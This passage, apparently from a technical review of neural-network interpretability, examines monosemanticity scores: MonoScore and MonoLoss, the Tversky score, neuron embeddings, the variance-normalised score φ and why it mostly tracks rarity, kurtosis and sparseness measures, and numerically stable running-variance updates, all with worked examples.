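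On 65,536 images, the pairwise program of Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues took 1,516 seconds and the single-pass one took 1.2 seconds, making it more than 1,200 times faster. For an SAE with 8,192 latents and batches of 2,048 images, one pass through the training data took 6.81 seconds without the score, 7.08 seconds with the single-pass version and 1,127 seconds with the pairwise version. Training with the single-pass version was therefore 159 times faster than with the pairwise version, and took only 4 percent longer than training without the score. These figures exclude the time needed to compute the embeddings, which the researchers had stored beforehand.

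### Training on MonoScore

The score takes so little computation that it can be used in training. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues add a term called MonoLoss, multiplied by a small weight, to the SAE's usual loss. MonoLoss is 1 minus the average MonoScore of the active latents in the current batch. The totals start from zero in every batch, so they contain no outdated activations.

The researchers trained four SAE designs on three image models and two collections of photographs, and MonoLoss raised the average MonoScore in 23 of the 24 combinations. They also measured class purity, the share of the images activating a latent that belong to its most common class. The table gives their results on ImageNet photographs for one design, BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest activations in each batch. Reconstruction is the share of variation that the SAE reproduces.

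| SAE trained on | Reconstruction, without → with MonoLoss | Average MonoScore | Class purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.846 → 0.840 | 0.437 → 0.602 | 0.144 → 0.462 |
| SigLIP2, another image-text model | 0.846 → 0.848 | 0.466 → 0.583 | 0.233 → 0.326 |
| An image classifier | 0.787 → 0.763 | 0.245 → 0.646 | 0.152 → 0.723 |

The rise in class purity is better evidence than the rise in MonoScore, because the training aimed to raise MonoScore but the loss does not use the class labels. Purity rose for all four designs and all three models, though it stayed below 0.08 for the oldest design. For example, one latent's strongest activations without MonoLoss came from polar bears and ice, but its weaker ones included sport and food. With MonoLoss, it responded mostly to bears at every activation strength.

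However, purity also rises when a latent responds to fewer images. The ImageNet set has 50 photographs per class, so a latent active on 500 photographs can't have a purity above 0.1. A latent active on only one photograph has a purity of 1, because purity doesn't account for how much of the class the latent misses.

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues also used MonoLoss to fine-tune image classifiers. When they applied it directly to the existing network, the model overfitted to a fixed subset of images that kept the score high, which shows the risk of training on a score. They avoided this by adding a new layer and applying the loss there. In one comparison of neurons with the same rank, 2,837 images activated the neuron trained without MonoLoss, and 73 activated the one trained with it.

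Accuracy changed little. The largest gain was for ResNet-50, a standard classifier, which went from 80.34 to 80.93 percent on ImageNet with the highest of the four weights tested. The other three weights left its accuracy slightly below the starting point. The benefit to the SAEs is more convincing, but even there the paper warns that the score depends on the quality of the embeddings.

### Comparing sets of active latents

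Filus and Pokuciński's Tversky Monosemanticity Score uses the SAE's latents instead of an outside encoder, describing each image by the set of latents active on it. A latent counts as active if its activation is above its average on the training data. To score a latent, they take up to 1,000 random pairs of images on which it is active, and for each pair they divide the number of latents active on both images by the number active on at least one. The score is the average of these fractions.

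Suppose the latents for wings, beaks, feathers and sky are active on one image, and those for wings, beaks, feathers and water on another. The images share three latents out of five, so this pair contributes 0.6 to the average for "wings". (Tversky's general formula can give different weights to the latents found only on the first image and those found only on the second, but Filus and Pokuciński set both weights to 1.)

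The score is based on the idea that a latent for a single feature tends to fire in similar surroundings. This is plausible for wings but not for stripes, which occur on zebras, shirts and road crossings. A latent that responds only to stripes would score badly, while one that responds to both plates and forks could score well because the two appear in the same scenes. Filus and Pokuciński recommend the score mainly for natural images, where features tend to have a consistent context.

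The score also depends on how many latents are active, because two images in a pair always share at least the latent being scored. If they share no others, the fraction is at its minimum, which is 1/19 (0.053) with 10 active latents per image and 1/127 (0.008) with 64. Filus and Pokuciński found clearly higher scores with 10 than with 32 or 64 in SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents per image, and this minimum could account for part of the difference.

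Agreement with MonoScore depends on the encoder. With DINOv3, the rank correlation between the two scores across latents was above 0.75 for 16 of 18 SAEs. With CLIP it ranged from 0.22 to 0.90.

Filus and Pokuciński also tested whether the scores predict anything useful. For each SAE, they trained a simple classifier on the latents to recognise 100 classes of photograph, then zeroed the latents with the largest weights for one class and measured the loss of accuracy on that class. Removing a class should be easier if a few latents encode it. The correlation between an SAE's average score and the loss of accuracy with four latents zeroed was as follows.

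| Model | Tversky score | MonoScore |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| DINOv3 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| BLIP2 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The Tversky score did better only for CLIP, the model with the highest baseline similarity. Each correlation is based on 18 SAEs that differ in sparsity, and the sparser ones often had both higher Tversky scores and larger losses. Some of the correlation may therefore come from sparsity alone.

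### Comparing what reaches the neuron

MonoScore and the Tversky score both compare everything in the image, including what does not affect the neuron. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (Foote, 2024) compares only what contributes to the activation. A neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the total. Foote uses the list of products, before they are added up, as the input's "neuron embedding". The distance between two inputs is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

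A neuron with weights (1, 1, 0) gives a total of 2 for each of the inputs (2, 0, 5), (2, 0, −5) and (0, 2, 5). The neuron embeddings are (2, 0, 0), (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), so the first two inputs are at distance 0 from each other and the third is at distance 1 from both. Comparing the inputs directly would be misleading. The first and second have a similarity of −0.72, and the first and third have a similarity of 0.86, only because of the last number in each input, which the neuron multiplies by zero.

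Foote tested the method on OpenAI's early language model GPT2-small. For each neuron, he collected up to 100 passages that activated it to at least 75 percent of its maximum, and grouped them by distance. One neuron's passages fell into six groups. The typical distance was 0.21 within groups and 0.73 between them, compared with 0.31 and 0.63 when he grouped the same passages by the unweighted inputs.

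Foote proposes several measures of polysemanticity based on these distances, including the mean distance, the maximum distance and the number of groups. These can give very different results. In one neuron, passages showing the main behaviour outnumbered those showing a rare one by almost 50 to 1. If passages had a similarity of 0.8 within each behaviour and 0 between them, the rare behaviour would raise the mean distance only from 0.20 to 0.23. It would raise the maximum distance to 1, but so could a single odd passage. The number of groups would show the second behaviour, but it depends on the distance at which groups merge, which Foote set at 0.5. Many neurons in GPT2-small have several related behaviours, such as responding to different phrases about numbers of events, and the merging distance determines whether these count as one feature or several.

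Neuron embeddings need no outside model and work for both text and images. But they compare the numbers a neuron receives, not what those numbers represent. If "French" reaches a neuron through one set of coordinates in recipes and another in contracts, the embeddings for the two kinds of text will be far apart even though the neuron responds to a single feature.

Foote also tried adding the distances to an SAE's training loss, using a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Comparing each input with all earlier ones would have been too slow, so he kept one average input per latent. Each new input that activated the latent was given a weight of a tenth in the updated average, so older inputs gradually lost influence. The extra loss made the latents more monosemantic by his measure and left fewer of them permanently inactive. However, the share of latents active at a time rose from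 2.4 to 9.1 percent. Replacing the layer's activations with this SAE's reconstruction lowered the network's accuracy by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the ordinary SAE.

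## The variance-normalised score

*Emergence Learning* (Wang, Di and colleagues, 2023), an early version of *Learning from Emergence*, proposed the Monosemantic Scale, which requires no labels or embeddings.

Suppose a neuron has already processed m inputs. Let z̄ be the mean of its activations on them and S² their variance, which is the sum of the squared distances from z̄ divided by m − 1. If the activation on the next input is z, its Monosemantic Scale is

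φ(z) = (z − z̄)² / S².

The variance-normalised score is the square of the number of standard deviations between a neuron's activation and its past mean. An activation three standard deviations above or below the mean scores 9.

Wang and colleagues give two reasons to expect monosemantic neurons to have high scores. First, such a neuron's activation on its feature is far from its usual value, which makes the numerator large. Second, any one feature is rare in a large and varied dataset, so the neuron is inactive on nearly every input and its few large activations hardly move the mean.

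One of their illustrations is a neuron that outputs 7 on pictures of cats and 1 on everything else. If one picture in 100 shows a cat, the mean is 1.06 and the variance is 0.01 × 5.94² + 0.99 × 0.06² = 0.3564. A cat picture scores 5.94²/0.3564 = 99, and any other picture scores 0.06²/0.3564 = 0.01. The cat pictures barely move the mean, but they account for 99 percent of the variance, so their frequency limits how high they can score.

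The score compares a neuron's activation with its own past activations rather than with those of other neurons in its layer. Wang and colleagues show the difference with five neurons whose past activations all have a variance of 1.

| Neuron | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation on the new input | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Past mean | 3 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| φ | 16 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

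The first neuron scores highest because its activation is four standard deviations below its mean. The third neuron has the same activation, −1, but scores 0 because −1 is its mean. If the five activations were compared with one another instead, the second neuron would stand out, because its activation is about 1.6 standard deviations above the layer's average of −0.6.

Wang and colleagues (2025) call φ the Monosemanticity Score. For a finished model, they take the mean and variance over the whole set of inputs, including the one they are scoring, which limits how high φ can go. If one of n activations is 1 and the rest are 0, the mean and variance are both 1/n, so the input with activation 1 scores (1 − 1/n)² × n = (n − 1)²/n. This is the highest possible score, and for ten inputs it is 8.1. With thousands of inputs, the limit hardly matters.

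A score based only on past inputs has the opposite problem. If a neuron has output only 0 so far, S² is 0 and its first nonzero output has no finite score. Wang and colleagues therefore add a small multiple of the layer's average variance to the denominator in MEmeL, their method for suppressing high-scoring activations during training. If the multiple is 0.01 and the average variance is 1, a neuron with a variance of 0.01 has a denominator of 0.02, which halves its scores, while the scores of a neuron with a variance of 1 barely change.

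### Why φ mainly measures rarity

If we average φ over the same inputs that supplied the mean and variance, every neuron gets almost exactly 1. The average of (z − z̄)² over m inputs is (m − 1)S²/m, and dividing by S² leaves (m − 1)/m, which is 0.999 for a thousand inputs. A perfect French detector and a neuron that outputs random noise therefore have the same average and differ only in how φ is distributed over the inputs, so the average can't be used to rank them.

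The simplest case is a neuron that is either off, at 0, or on, at some value a. Suppose it is on for a share p of the inputs. Its mean is pa, and its variance is p(1 − p)a². When the neuron is on, its distance from the mean is (1 − p)a, so

φ = (1 − p)²a² / (p(1 − p)a²) = (1 − p)/p.

The strength of the response, a, cancels out of the score. When the neuron is on, it scores 99 if it is on for 1 percent of inputs, 9 if it is on for 10 percent and 1 if it is on for half of them. If p is the fraction of inputs that turn the neuron on, its score when off is p/(1 − p), which is close to 0 for a rare feature.

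A neuron that is on for every French text and off for all others satisfies even the strict definition of monosemanticity, but its φ on French text depends only on how rare French text is in the collection. The same neuron scores 99 if 1 percent of the collection is French, 1 if half of it is, and 0.11 if 90 percent is.

Suppose a neuron is on for texts in Welsh and for texts about chess, each of which makes up 0.5 percent of the collection, with no text in both groups. It is on for 1 percent of the inputs, so it scores 99. A neuron that responds to ten unrelated features, each found in 0.1 percent of the texts, also scores 99. A neuron that responds only to one feature, found in 2 percent of the texts, scores 49, so φ ranks the monosemantic neuron below both polysemantic ones.

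Any score that uses only the distribution of activations has this problem. The neuron for Welsh and chess outputs the value *a* on 1 percent of inputs and 0 on the rest, and so does a neuron for a single feature that occurs in 1 percent of inputs. Their distributions are identical, so they must get the same score.

Both responses still score far above average when they differ in strength. Suppose the neuron outputs 1 on Welsh and 0.5 on chess. The mean is 0.0075 and the variance is about 0.0062, so Welsh scores 159 and chess 39, compared with an average of 1. Welsh would score 199 if the neuron responded to it alone, so the chess response lowers its score a little.

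If all features were equally common, φ would correctly give lower scores to neurons that responded to more of them, because those neurons would be on more often. If each feature were present 0.5 percent of the time, for example, a neuron for one feature would score 199, a neuron for two would score 99 and a neuron for five would score 39. But real features differ widely in frequency. French may be a hundred times as common in a collection as the phrase "social security", and a difference of that size can easily outweigh the difference between responding to one feature and responding to five.

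This reading is consistent with the researchers' own descriptions. Wang and colleagues write in 2025 that the score is based on sparsity, and Yan and colleagues class it as a proxy that relies on activation sparsity.

### Background noise

Real neurons fluctuate even when their feature is absent. Suppose these fluctuations have variance σ² and the feature, when present, adds a to the activation. The total variance is σ² + p(1 − p)a², and a typical activation on the feature is (1 − p)a above the mean. If p is small, 1 − p is close to 1, which gives

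φ ≈ a² / (σ² + p·a²), or equivalently 1/φ ≈ p + (σ/a)².

The second form shows that rarity and noise each limit the score. If the response is five times as large as the usual fluctuation, (σ/a)² is 0.04 and a typical response can't score above 25, however rare the feature is. If the feature appears in 1 percent of inputs, that response scores about 20. A noise-free neuron that is on for 1 input in 21, or 4.8 percent, would also score 20, so we can't infer how rarely a neuron is active from φ alone.

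Noise alone also produces high scores. If a neuron's activations follow a normal distribution, 0.27 percent of them are more than three standard deviations from the mean and so have φ above 9. In a layer of 4,096 such neurons, about 11 would exceed 9 on an average input, even if none of them detected a feature.

### Sign, scale and resting level

Adding a constant to all of a neuron's activations leaves φ unchanged, and so does multiplying them by any nonzero number, including a negative one. In MEmeL, this is only approximately true because of the extra term in the denominator. We can therefore use φ to compare neurons with very different activation ranges, unlike the mean difference in sparse probing.

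The score does not depend on a neuron's resting level either, so the English neuron of Wang and colleagues can score highly when its activation drops. If a neuron is at 1 on 99 percent of inputs and at 0 on the rest, each drop to 0 scores 99.

However, because the score ignores the sign, it can be equally high for two unrelated features. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 for one feature, −1 for an unrelated one and 0 otherwise, with each feature on 0.5 percent of inputs. The mean is 0 and the variance is 0.01, so both responses score 100. The addition neuron of Arora and colleagues is a real neuron with such a double role.

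Skewness, the average cube of (z − z̄)/S, keeps the sign of each deviation and would distinguish this case. It is 0 for the neuron with opposite responses and 9.8 for one that outputs 1 on 1 percent of inputs and 0 otherwise. It would not help with the Welsh and chess example, because both responses are positive.

### Kurtosis and sparseness

The average of φ² varies from neuron to neuron, although the average of φ is always about 1. The average of φ² is the kurtosis, the average of (z − z̄)⁴/S⁴. It is about 1 plus the variance of φ, so it is high when a few inputs have very high scores and most have low ones.

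A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Some researchers subtract 3 to get the "excess" kurtosis, as *Deep Gated Hebbian Predictive Coding* does in a model of the visual system. That work follows neuroscience in using kurtosis to measure how selective a single neuron is.

For the on-off neuron, a share p of the inputs has φ = (1 − p)/p and the rest have p/(1 − p). The average of the squares is

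(1 − p)²/p + p²/(1 − p) = 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3.

A perfect detector has a kurtosis of 98 if its feature is present in 1 percent of inputs, but only 1, the lowest possible value, if it is present in 50 percent. Between 21 and 79 percent, its kurtosis is lower than that of normally distributed noise. For example, a neuron that perfectly detects French would score 1.8 on a collection that is 30 percent French.

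Neuroscientists also use the Treves-Rolls measure, named after the two researchers who proposed it. *Diversity priors for learning early visual features* gives it for one neuron with responses r across many stimuli:

T = 1 − (average of r)² / (average of r²).

For the on-off neuron, the average of r is pa and the average of r² is pa², so T = 1 − p²a²/(pa²) = 1 − p. With n stimuli, the highest possible value of T is 1 − 1/n. *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons* divides T by this maximum, so that a neuron that responds to only one stimulus scores 1.

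Hoyer, in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, proposed a similar measure for any list of n numbers:

H = (√n − Σ|x| / √(Σx²)) / (√n − 1).

H is 1 if only one number differs from zero and 0 if all have the same size. If an on-off neuron has activation a on pn of n inputs and 0 on the rest, Σ|x| is pna and √(Σx²) is a√(pn). Their ratio is √(pn), so H is close to 1 − √p when n is large.

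If the Treves-Rolls measure T uses absolute values, it always ranks neurons in the same order as Hoyer's measure H on the same number of inputs. The square of Hoyer's ratio is n(1 − T), so H is close to 1 − √(1 − T) for large n.

The table compares the measures on several invented neurons. Hoyer's value is for a very large number of inputs, and the Treves-Rolls measure uses absolute values.

| Neuron | Highest φ | Kurtosis | Treves-Rolls | Hoyer |
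|---|---|---|---|---|
| On for 0.1% of inputs | 999 | 998 | 0.999 | 0.97 |
| On for 1% | 99 | 98 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| On for 10% | 9 | 8.1 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| On for 50% | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| On for 99% | 99 (when off) | 98 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 7 on 1% (cats), otherwise 1 | 99 | 98 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 1 on 1%, otherwise 0.1 or −0.1 equally often | 49.5 | 25 | 0.40 | 0.23 |

For neurons that rest at zero and are on for less than half of the inputs, all four columns give the same order. *Diversity priors* treats kurtosis and the Treves-Rolls measure as interchangeable, citing work by Willmore and Tolhurst that found them highly correlated. That may be reasonable for firing rates, which can't be negative and are often near zero. But they aren't interchangeable for a neuron that rests at another level, such as the cat neuron, because φ and kurtosis measure distance from the neuron's mean, while the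 other two measure distance from zero.

Small background values lower the zero-based measures sharply. *An Integrated Framework for Assessing Interpretability in Exploratory Factor Analysis* (2026) makes this criticism of Hoyer's measure in another field, where the background is many negligible but non-zero entries in a statistical model. In the last row of the table, fluctuations a tenth as large as the response lower Hoyer's measure from 0.90 to 0.23. They also halve φ and cut kurtosis to about a quarter of its value.

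Negative activations cause a further problem for the Treves-Rolls measure if it is calculated without absolute values. If a neuron outputs noise with a mean of 0, the average of r is 0 and T is 1, a perfect score. *Effects of Isoflurane Anesthesia on Ensemble Patterns of Ca2+ Activity*, a study of the mouse visual cortex, uses absolute values to allow for negative responses. With absolute values, normally distributed noise with a mean of 0 scores 0.36.

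Hoyer's measure shares one advantage with φ, in that rescaling all the values leaves it unchanged. *A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026) uses it for that reason, but acknowledges that it arguably measures skewness rather than sparsity.

"Sparsity" can mean that a neuron is active on few inputs or that an input activates few neurons. φ concerns the first meaning. Yan and colleagues measure activation sparsity in their own experiments by the variance across the neurons of a layer, which concerns the second. One does not imply the other. If every neuron in a layer were active on the same 1 percent of inputs, each neuron would score 99 on those inputs, even though each of those inputs would activate the whole layer.

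### Kurtosis in language models

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that recur in models trained from five different random starting points. They compared activations over 100 million tokens and called a neuron universal if its best matches in the other models correlated with it much more strongly than a random baseline. In one medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons were universal. Most of these had a clear interpretation. For example, one neuron activates almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma.

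The universal neurons' values just before the activation function also had very high skewness and kurtosis. These pre-activation values were usually negative and occasionally very positive, as Gurnee and colleagues would expect of monosemantic neurons. The other neurons' values typically had a skewness near 0 and a kurtosis near 3, like a normal distribution.

This contrast makes sense because the sum of many small, independent feature responses tends towards a normal distribution. If a neuron responds equally to k independent features, each present on 1 percent of inputs, its excess kurtosis is 95/k, which gives 95 for one feature, 9.5 for ten and just under 1 for a hundred. Kurtosis near 3 is therefore a plausible sign of heavy superposition. Kurtosis is much less useful for distinguishing one feature from two, since two features that are each half as common give about the same value as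 one. The study also selected neurons for universality before measuring their kurtosis, so it does not show how many high-kurtosis neurons are polysemantic.

Some interpretable neurons should have low kurtosis because their activation changes gradually instead of spiking on rare inputs. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons whose activation depends on a token's position in the text. If such a neuron's activation rose evenly from the first position to the last, its kurtosis would be 1.8 and its φ would never exceed 3, even though it responded only to position.

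*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) applies kurtosis to a neuron's weights instead of its activations. It uses the output weights to calculate how strongly the neuron promotes or suppresses each token in the vocabulary, then takes the kurtosis of those values. This requires no inputs. Among neurons that earlier work had linked to single concepts, the median neuron scored higher than 90 percent of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and higher than 95 percent in OLMo-7B.

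Avrahamy and colleagues also suggest that a low-kurtosis neuron may combine several high-kurtosis directions, and built a method that searches for them by rotating the neuron's weights. To test a direction, they had a language model describe it, then write texts that did and did not match the description. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more strongly for 71 percent of the directions, compared with 49 percent for the best alternative based on SAE latents. This supports kurtosis as a guide to interpretable directions. But a high score on output weights shows only that the neuron promotes a narrow set of tokens, which it might do in response to many unrelated inputs.

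*CRANE* (2026) uses kurtosis to look for neurons that a model needs for a particular language. It measures each neuron's relevance to the model's output on texts in one language, then compares the kurtosis of those relevance values with the kurtosis in other languages. For French, this favours neurons that matter greatly for a few French texts and little for the rest. A neuron that mattered about equally for every French text could have a low kurtosis, although it would be the better example of a French neuron.

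### Turning φ into a score for a neuron

φ scores one activation, so ranking neurons requires a summary over many inputs. Since the plain average is always about 1, the summary has to give extra weight to the high values.

The maximum is the simplest choice, but it tends to grow with the number of inputs. A neuron that outputs normally distributed noise scores above 6.6 on about one input in 100 and above 24 on about one in a million. Given enough data, noise alone reaches the score of a real detector whose response is five times its background fluctuation. One faulty input can also determine the maximum.

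An upper quantile, such as the value that φ exceeds on only one input in 1,000, is more stable. For normal noise it is 10.8, however many inputs there are. For an on-off neuron that is on for 1 percent of inputs, it is 99. But if the neuron is on for only 0.05 percent of inputs, the quantile falls among the inputs where the neuron is off, and the score is 0.0005. The choice of quantile therefore determines when a feature is too rare for the score to detect.

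Kurtosis doesn't require choosing a quantile, but it can also miss rare features when there is background noise. For a rare feature and normally distributed noise, kurtosis is approximately 3 + pφ², where φ is the score of a typical response. As the feature gets rarer, φ approaches its limit while p keeps shrinking, so kurtosis falls back towards 3. The table gives the exact values for a response five times the standard deviation of the noise.

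| Share of inputs with the feature | φ of a typical response | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 13.6 | 8.0 |
| 1% | 19.6 | 6.7 |
| 0.1% | 24.3 | 3.6 |
| 0.01% | 24.9 | 3.1 |

At a frequency of 0.01 percent, the neuron's kurtosis is almost the same as that of pure noise, even though its individual responses score higher than at any other frequency in the table.

Wang and colleagues (2025) take the highest average for any labelled feature. This makes the score depend on labels but can partly correct for rarity. Suppose the set contains nine equally common languages. A noise-free detector of one language is on for 1/9 of the inputs and scores 8, while a detector of two is on for 2/9 and scores 3.5. Because the languages are equally common, a noise-free detector is on more often only if it responds to more of them. If French made up 30 percent of the set and Italian 10 percent, a perfect French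 detector would score 2.3 and a perfect Italian one 9.

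## Updating the mean and variance batch by batch

Computing φ during training requires the mean and variance of everything a neuron has output so far. Storing every activation is impractical because, at four bytes each, the activations of a 2,560-neuron layer would fill about 10 terabytes over a billion tokens. Wang and colleagues instead store only each neuron's current mean and variance and one count of past values, shared by all neurons, and update them after every batch.

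### The update formulas

Suppose a neuron has m past activations with mean μ and variance v, and a new batch adds b more, with mean μ′ and variance v′. Lemma 3.2 in *Learning from Emergence* gives the mean and variance of all m + b values:

μ_new = (mμ + bμ′) / (m + b)

v_new = mb(μ − μ′)² / ((m + b − 1)(m + b)) + (bv′ + (m − 1)v) / (m + b − 1).

The first formula holds because the old values add up to mμ and the new ones to bμ′, and the overall mean is the sum of these totals divided by the number of values.

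To update the variance, we need the sum of all the values' squared distances from the new mean c. The old values' squared distances from their own mean μ add up to (m − 1)v. Measuring from c instead adds m(μ − c)², because the old values' deviations from μ sum to zero, so the cross term vanishes. In the same way, the new values contribute bv′ + b(μ′ − c)².

Now let c be the new mean. It lies between μ and μ′, at a distance of b(μ − μ′)/(m + b) from the first and m(μ − μ′)/(m + b) from the second, ignoring signs. The two extra terms are therefore

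mb²(μ − μ′)²/(m + b)² + bm²(μ − μ′)²/(m + b)² = mb(μ − μ′)²/(m + b).

Adding this to (m − 1)v + bv′ and dividing by m + b − 1 gives the second formula. So the new variance combines the spread within the old values, the spread within the batch and the gap between the two means.

For example, let the past values be 0, 1, 0 and 1. Their mean is 0.5, and each is 0.5 away from it, so the variance is 4 × 0.25/3 = 1/3. The new batch is 0 and 6, with μ′ = 3 and v′ = 9. Then

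μ_new = (4 × 0.5 + 2 × 3)/6 = 1.333

v_new = 4 × 2 × 2.5²/(5 × 6) + (2 × 9 + 3 × 1/3)/5 = 1.667 + 3.8 = 5.467.

Computing the variance of 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and 6 directly gives the same result.

It is easy to miss that the stored variance v has a denominator of m − 1, while the batch variance v′ has a denominator of b. Using b − 1 for the batch as well would make v′ 18 and the new variance 9.07. With batches of thousands of values, the difference would be negligible.

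### Earlier versions, and the problem of rounding

The lemma is older than neural network interpretability. Welford (1962), in *Note on a Method for Calculating Corrected Sums of Squares and Products*, gave the version for one new value at a time. If S is the sum of squared distances from the mean for the first n − 1 values, the next value z changes it to

S_new = S + ((n − 1)/n)(z − μ)²,

where μ is the mean of the earlier values. The squared distance in this formula is the numerator of φ, so a program that uses Welford's method has already done half the work of scoring the activation. Chan, Golub and LeVeque (1979), in *Updating Formulae and a Pairwise Algorithm for Computing Sample Variances*, extended the method to two samples of any size. Dividing their result by m + b − 1 gives the variance formula in Lemma 3.2.

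Welford wanted to avoid a shortcut that was then the usual way to compute a variance. The shortcut keeps the sum of the values and the sum of their squares, and computes

S = Σz² − (Σz)²/n.

This is algebraically correct and also needs only two stored numbers. But if the values are far from zero and close together, the two terms are large and nearly equal. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, and the subtraction cancels most of the accurate digits.

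Suppose a neuron outputs 70, 71, 70 and 71. The sum of the squares is 19,882, and the square of the sum divided by 4 is 19,881, so their difference, S, is 1. If the computer rounds every intermediate result to three significant digits, the two terms become 19,800 and 19,900. S is then −100 and the variance is −33, which would make φ negative. With the same rounding, Welford's method gives S = 1.04.

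Chan, Golub and LeVeque (1983), in *Algorithms for Computing the Sample Variance*, call a negative result "a blessing in disguise" because it at least alerts the programmer. They describe the risk with κ, roughly the mean divided by the standard deviation. For n values and a rounding error of u per operation, the relative error can be as large as about nκ²u with the shortcut and nκu with updating. In the example, the neuron's κ is about 141, so the first bound is 141 times the second. A neuron's resting level therefore affects the accuracy of the computed φ, even though it would not change φ in exact arithmetic.

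In their 1979 experiments, Chan and colleagues generated 1,024 random values with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.0001, and counted the correct digits in the result. A negative count means the error was larger than the true value.

| Method | Correct digits |
|---|---|
| Subtracting two sums | −4.0 |
| Updating one value at a time | 0.4 |
| Updating in groups of 16 | 3.0 |
| One value at a time, with the running sum in double precision | 4.4 |

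Few neurons are likely to have a mean 10,000 times their standard deviation, but these tests used about six digits of precision, and networks are often trained in 16-bit formats that keep only two or three digits. Updating in batches, as in Lemma 3.2, helps because it requires fewer operations on the running totals. Storing the running mean and variance at higher precision than the activations helps more and adds little overhead.

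### Scoring before updating

Wang and colleagues' algorithm scores every activation in a batch against the old mean and variance, and only then updates them. In the example, the 6 is 5.5 above the old mean, so it scores 5.5²/(1/3) = 90.75. If the algorithm updated first, the 6 would score only (6 − 1.333)²/5.467 = 3.98.

The second score is low because the 6 has raised both the mean and the variance that the program uses to score it. A larger activation would barely raise this score. An activation of 60 would score 10,621 against the past values, but 4.16 against statistics that include it.

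The score of a single 1 among zeros, (n − 1)²/n, is the ceiling for any value scored this way. To see why, suppose one of n values is at distance d from the mean of all n. The distances from a mean always add up to zero, so the other n − 1 values must have distances that add up to −d. Their squares are smallest if they share this equally, which makes their sum d²/(n − 1). All the squared distances together therefore come to at least

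d² + d²/(n − 1) = d²n/(n − 1).

If one of n values is a distance d from their mean, the squared deviations sum to at least d²n/(n − 1). The variance is this sum divided by n − 1, so it is at least d²n/(n − 1)². Therefore d² divided by the variance is at most (n − 1)²/n, which for six values is 25/6, or about 4.17.

Scoring an activation before or after the update makes less difference when there are many past values and only one unusual value. If an activation scores φ against m past values and m is large, its score after the update is about φ/(1 + φ/m). With 1,000 past values, a score of 10 becomes 9.9, but a score of 1,000 becomes 500.

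The order of scoring and updating matters more when many inputs in a batch share a feature. Suppose a neuron's 900 past activations have a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.01, and it outputs 1 on each of 100 French tokens in the next batch. Using only the past mean and variance, each French token scores 1/0.01 = 100. Including the batch raises the mean to 0.1 and the variance to about 0.099, so each token scores 0.9²/0.099 ≈ 8.2, far below the ceiling of about 998.

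Scoring a batch before updating the mean and variance keeps its values from affecting their own scores, but they still affect scores in later batches. Once the statistics include the 6, another 6 in the next batch scores 3.98. A feature can therefore get a very high score when it first appears and much lower scores soon afterwards, even if the neuron responds identically each time.

The update needs the original activations. MEmeL replaces a high-scoring activation with the neuron's past mean before passing it to the next layer. If the program also used the replacement in its statistics, the batch of 0 and 6 would count as 0 and 0.5. The variance would fall to 0.242, and the next 6 would score 129 instead of 3.98 because the statistics would not include the earlier 6.

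Scoring against the past also makes early scores unreliable. If a neuron outputs independent, normally distributed noise, its average score against m past values is

(m + 1)(m − 1) / (m(m − 3)).

The average score is 3.75 after four values, 1.41 after ten and 1.03 after a hundred. It is above 1 because the estimated mean is slightly wrong and because underestimating the variance inflates a score more than overestimating it reduces the score. Wang and colleagues therefore suppress nothing for a set number of training steps, while still updating the statistics.

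### Memory and multiple devices

At four bytes per number, the mean and variance of 2,560 neurons take up about 20 kilobytes, however long training lasts. The work per batch also stays the same, since the program handles each new activation a fixed number of times and never returns to the old ones. (This excludes the cost of picking out the highest scores.)

The memory needed for the statistics depends on what counts as a neuron. In their 2025 paper, Wang and colleagues count 5,242,880 neurons in a single layer of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. This is the layer's width (2,560) multiplied by the number of tokens in a full-length passage (2,048), so they apparently count each coordinate separately at every token position. The statistics would then take up about 42 megabytes per layer, which is still small compared with the model.

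Large models train on several processors, each handling part of the batch. Wang and colleagues used four GPUs but do not explain how they combined the statistics. The formula for merging two samples makes combining them straightforward, and Chan and colleagues recommended it for parallel computers in 1983. Each processor computes the mean and variance of its own part, the program merges these into μ′ and v′ for the whole batch, and every processor applies the same update.

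Averaging the devices' variances would give the wrong variance for the batch, because it leaves out the differences between their means. Suppose one device receives the 0 from the example and another receives the 6. Each device's variance is 0, so the average is 0, although v′ for the batch is 9. The updated variance would be 1.87 instead of 5.47, and the next 6 would score 11.7 instead of 3.98.

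Merging the running statistics instead of the batch statistics causes a different error, because it counts the shared past twice. If both devices first added their new value to the shared past of 0, 1, 0 and 1, and the program then merged the results, the variance would be 3.33. The devices could avoid communicating by keeping separate statistics, but each would then have seen less data, and the same activation could get different scores on different devices.

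### Tokens from the same passage

The update formulas are exact for any set of values, but how well the result predicts future activations depends on how varied those values are. Tokens in a passage usually share a language and a topic, so a neuron's activations on them tend to be similar. A batch of 16 passages with 2,048 tokens each contains 32,768 values but gives much less information than 32,768 tokens from different passages would.

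We can estimate how much less. Let ρ be the correlation between a neuron's activations on two tokens from the same passage, and σ² the variance of its activations overall. The variance of the average over a passage of g tokens is the sum of g variances of σ² and g(g − 1) covariances of ρσ², divided by g²:

σ²(1 + (g − 1)ρ)/g.

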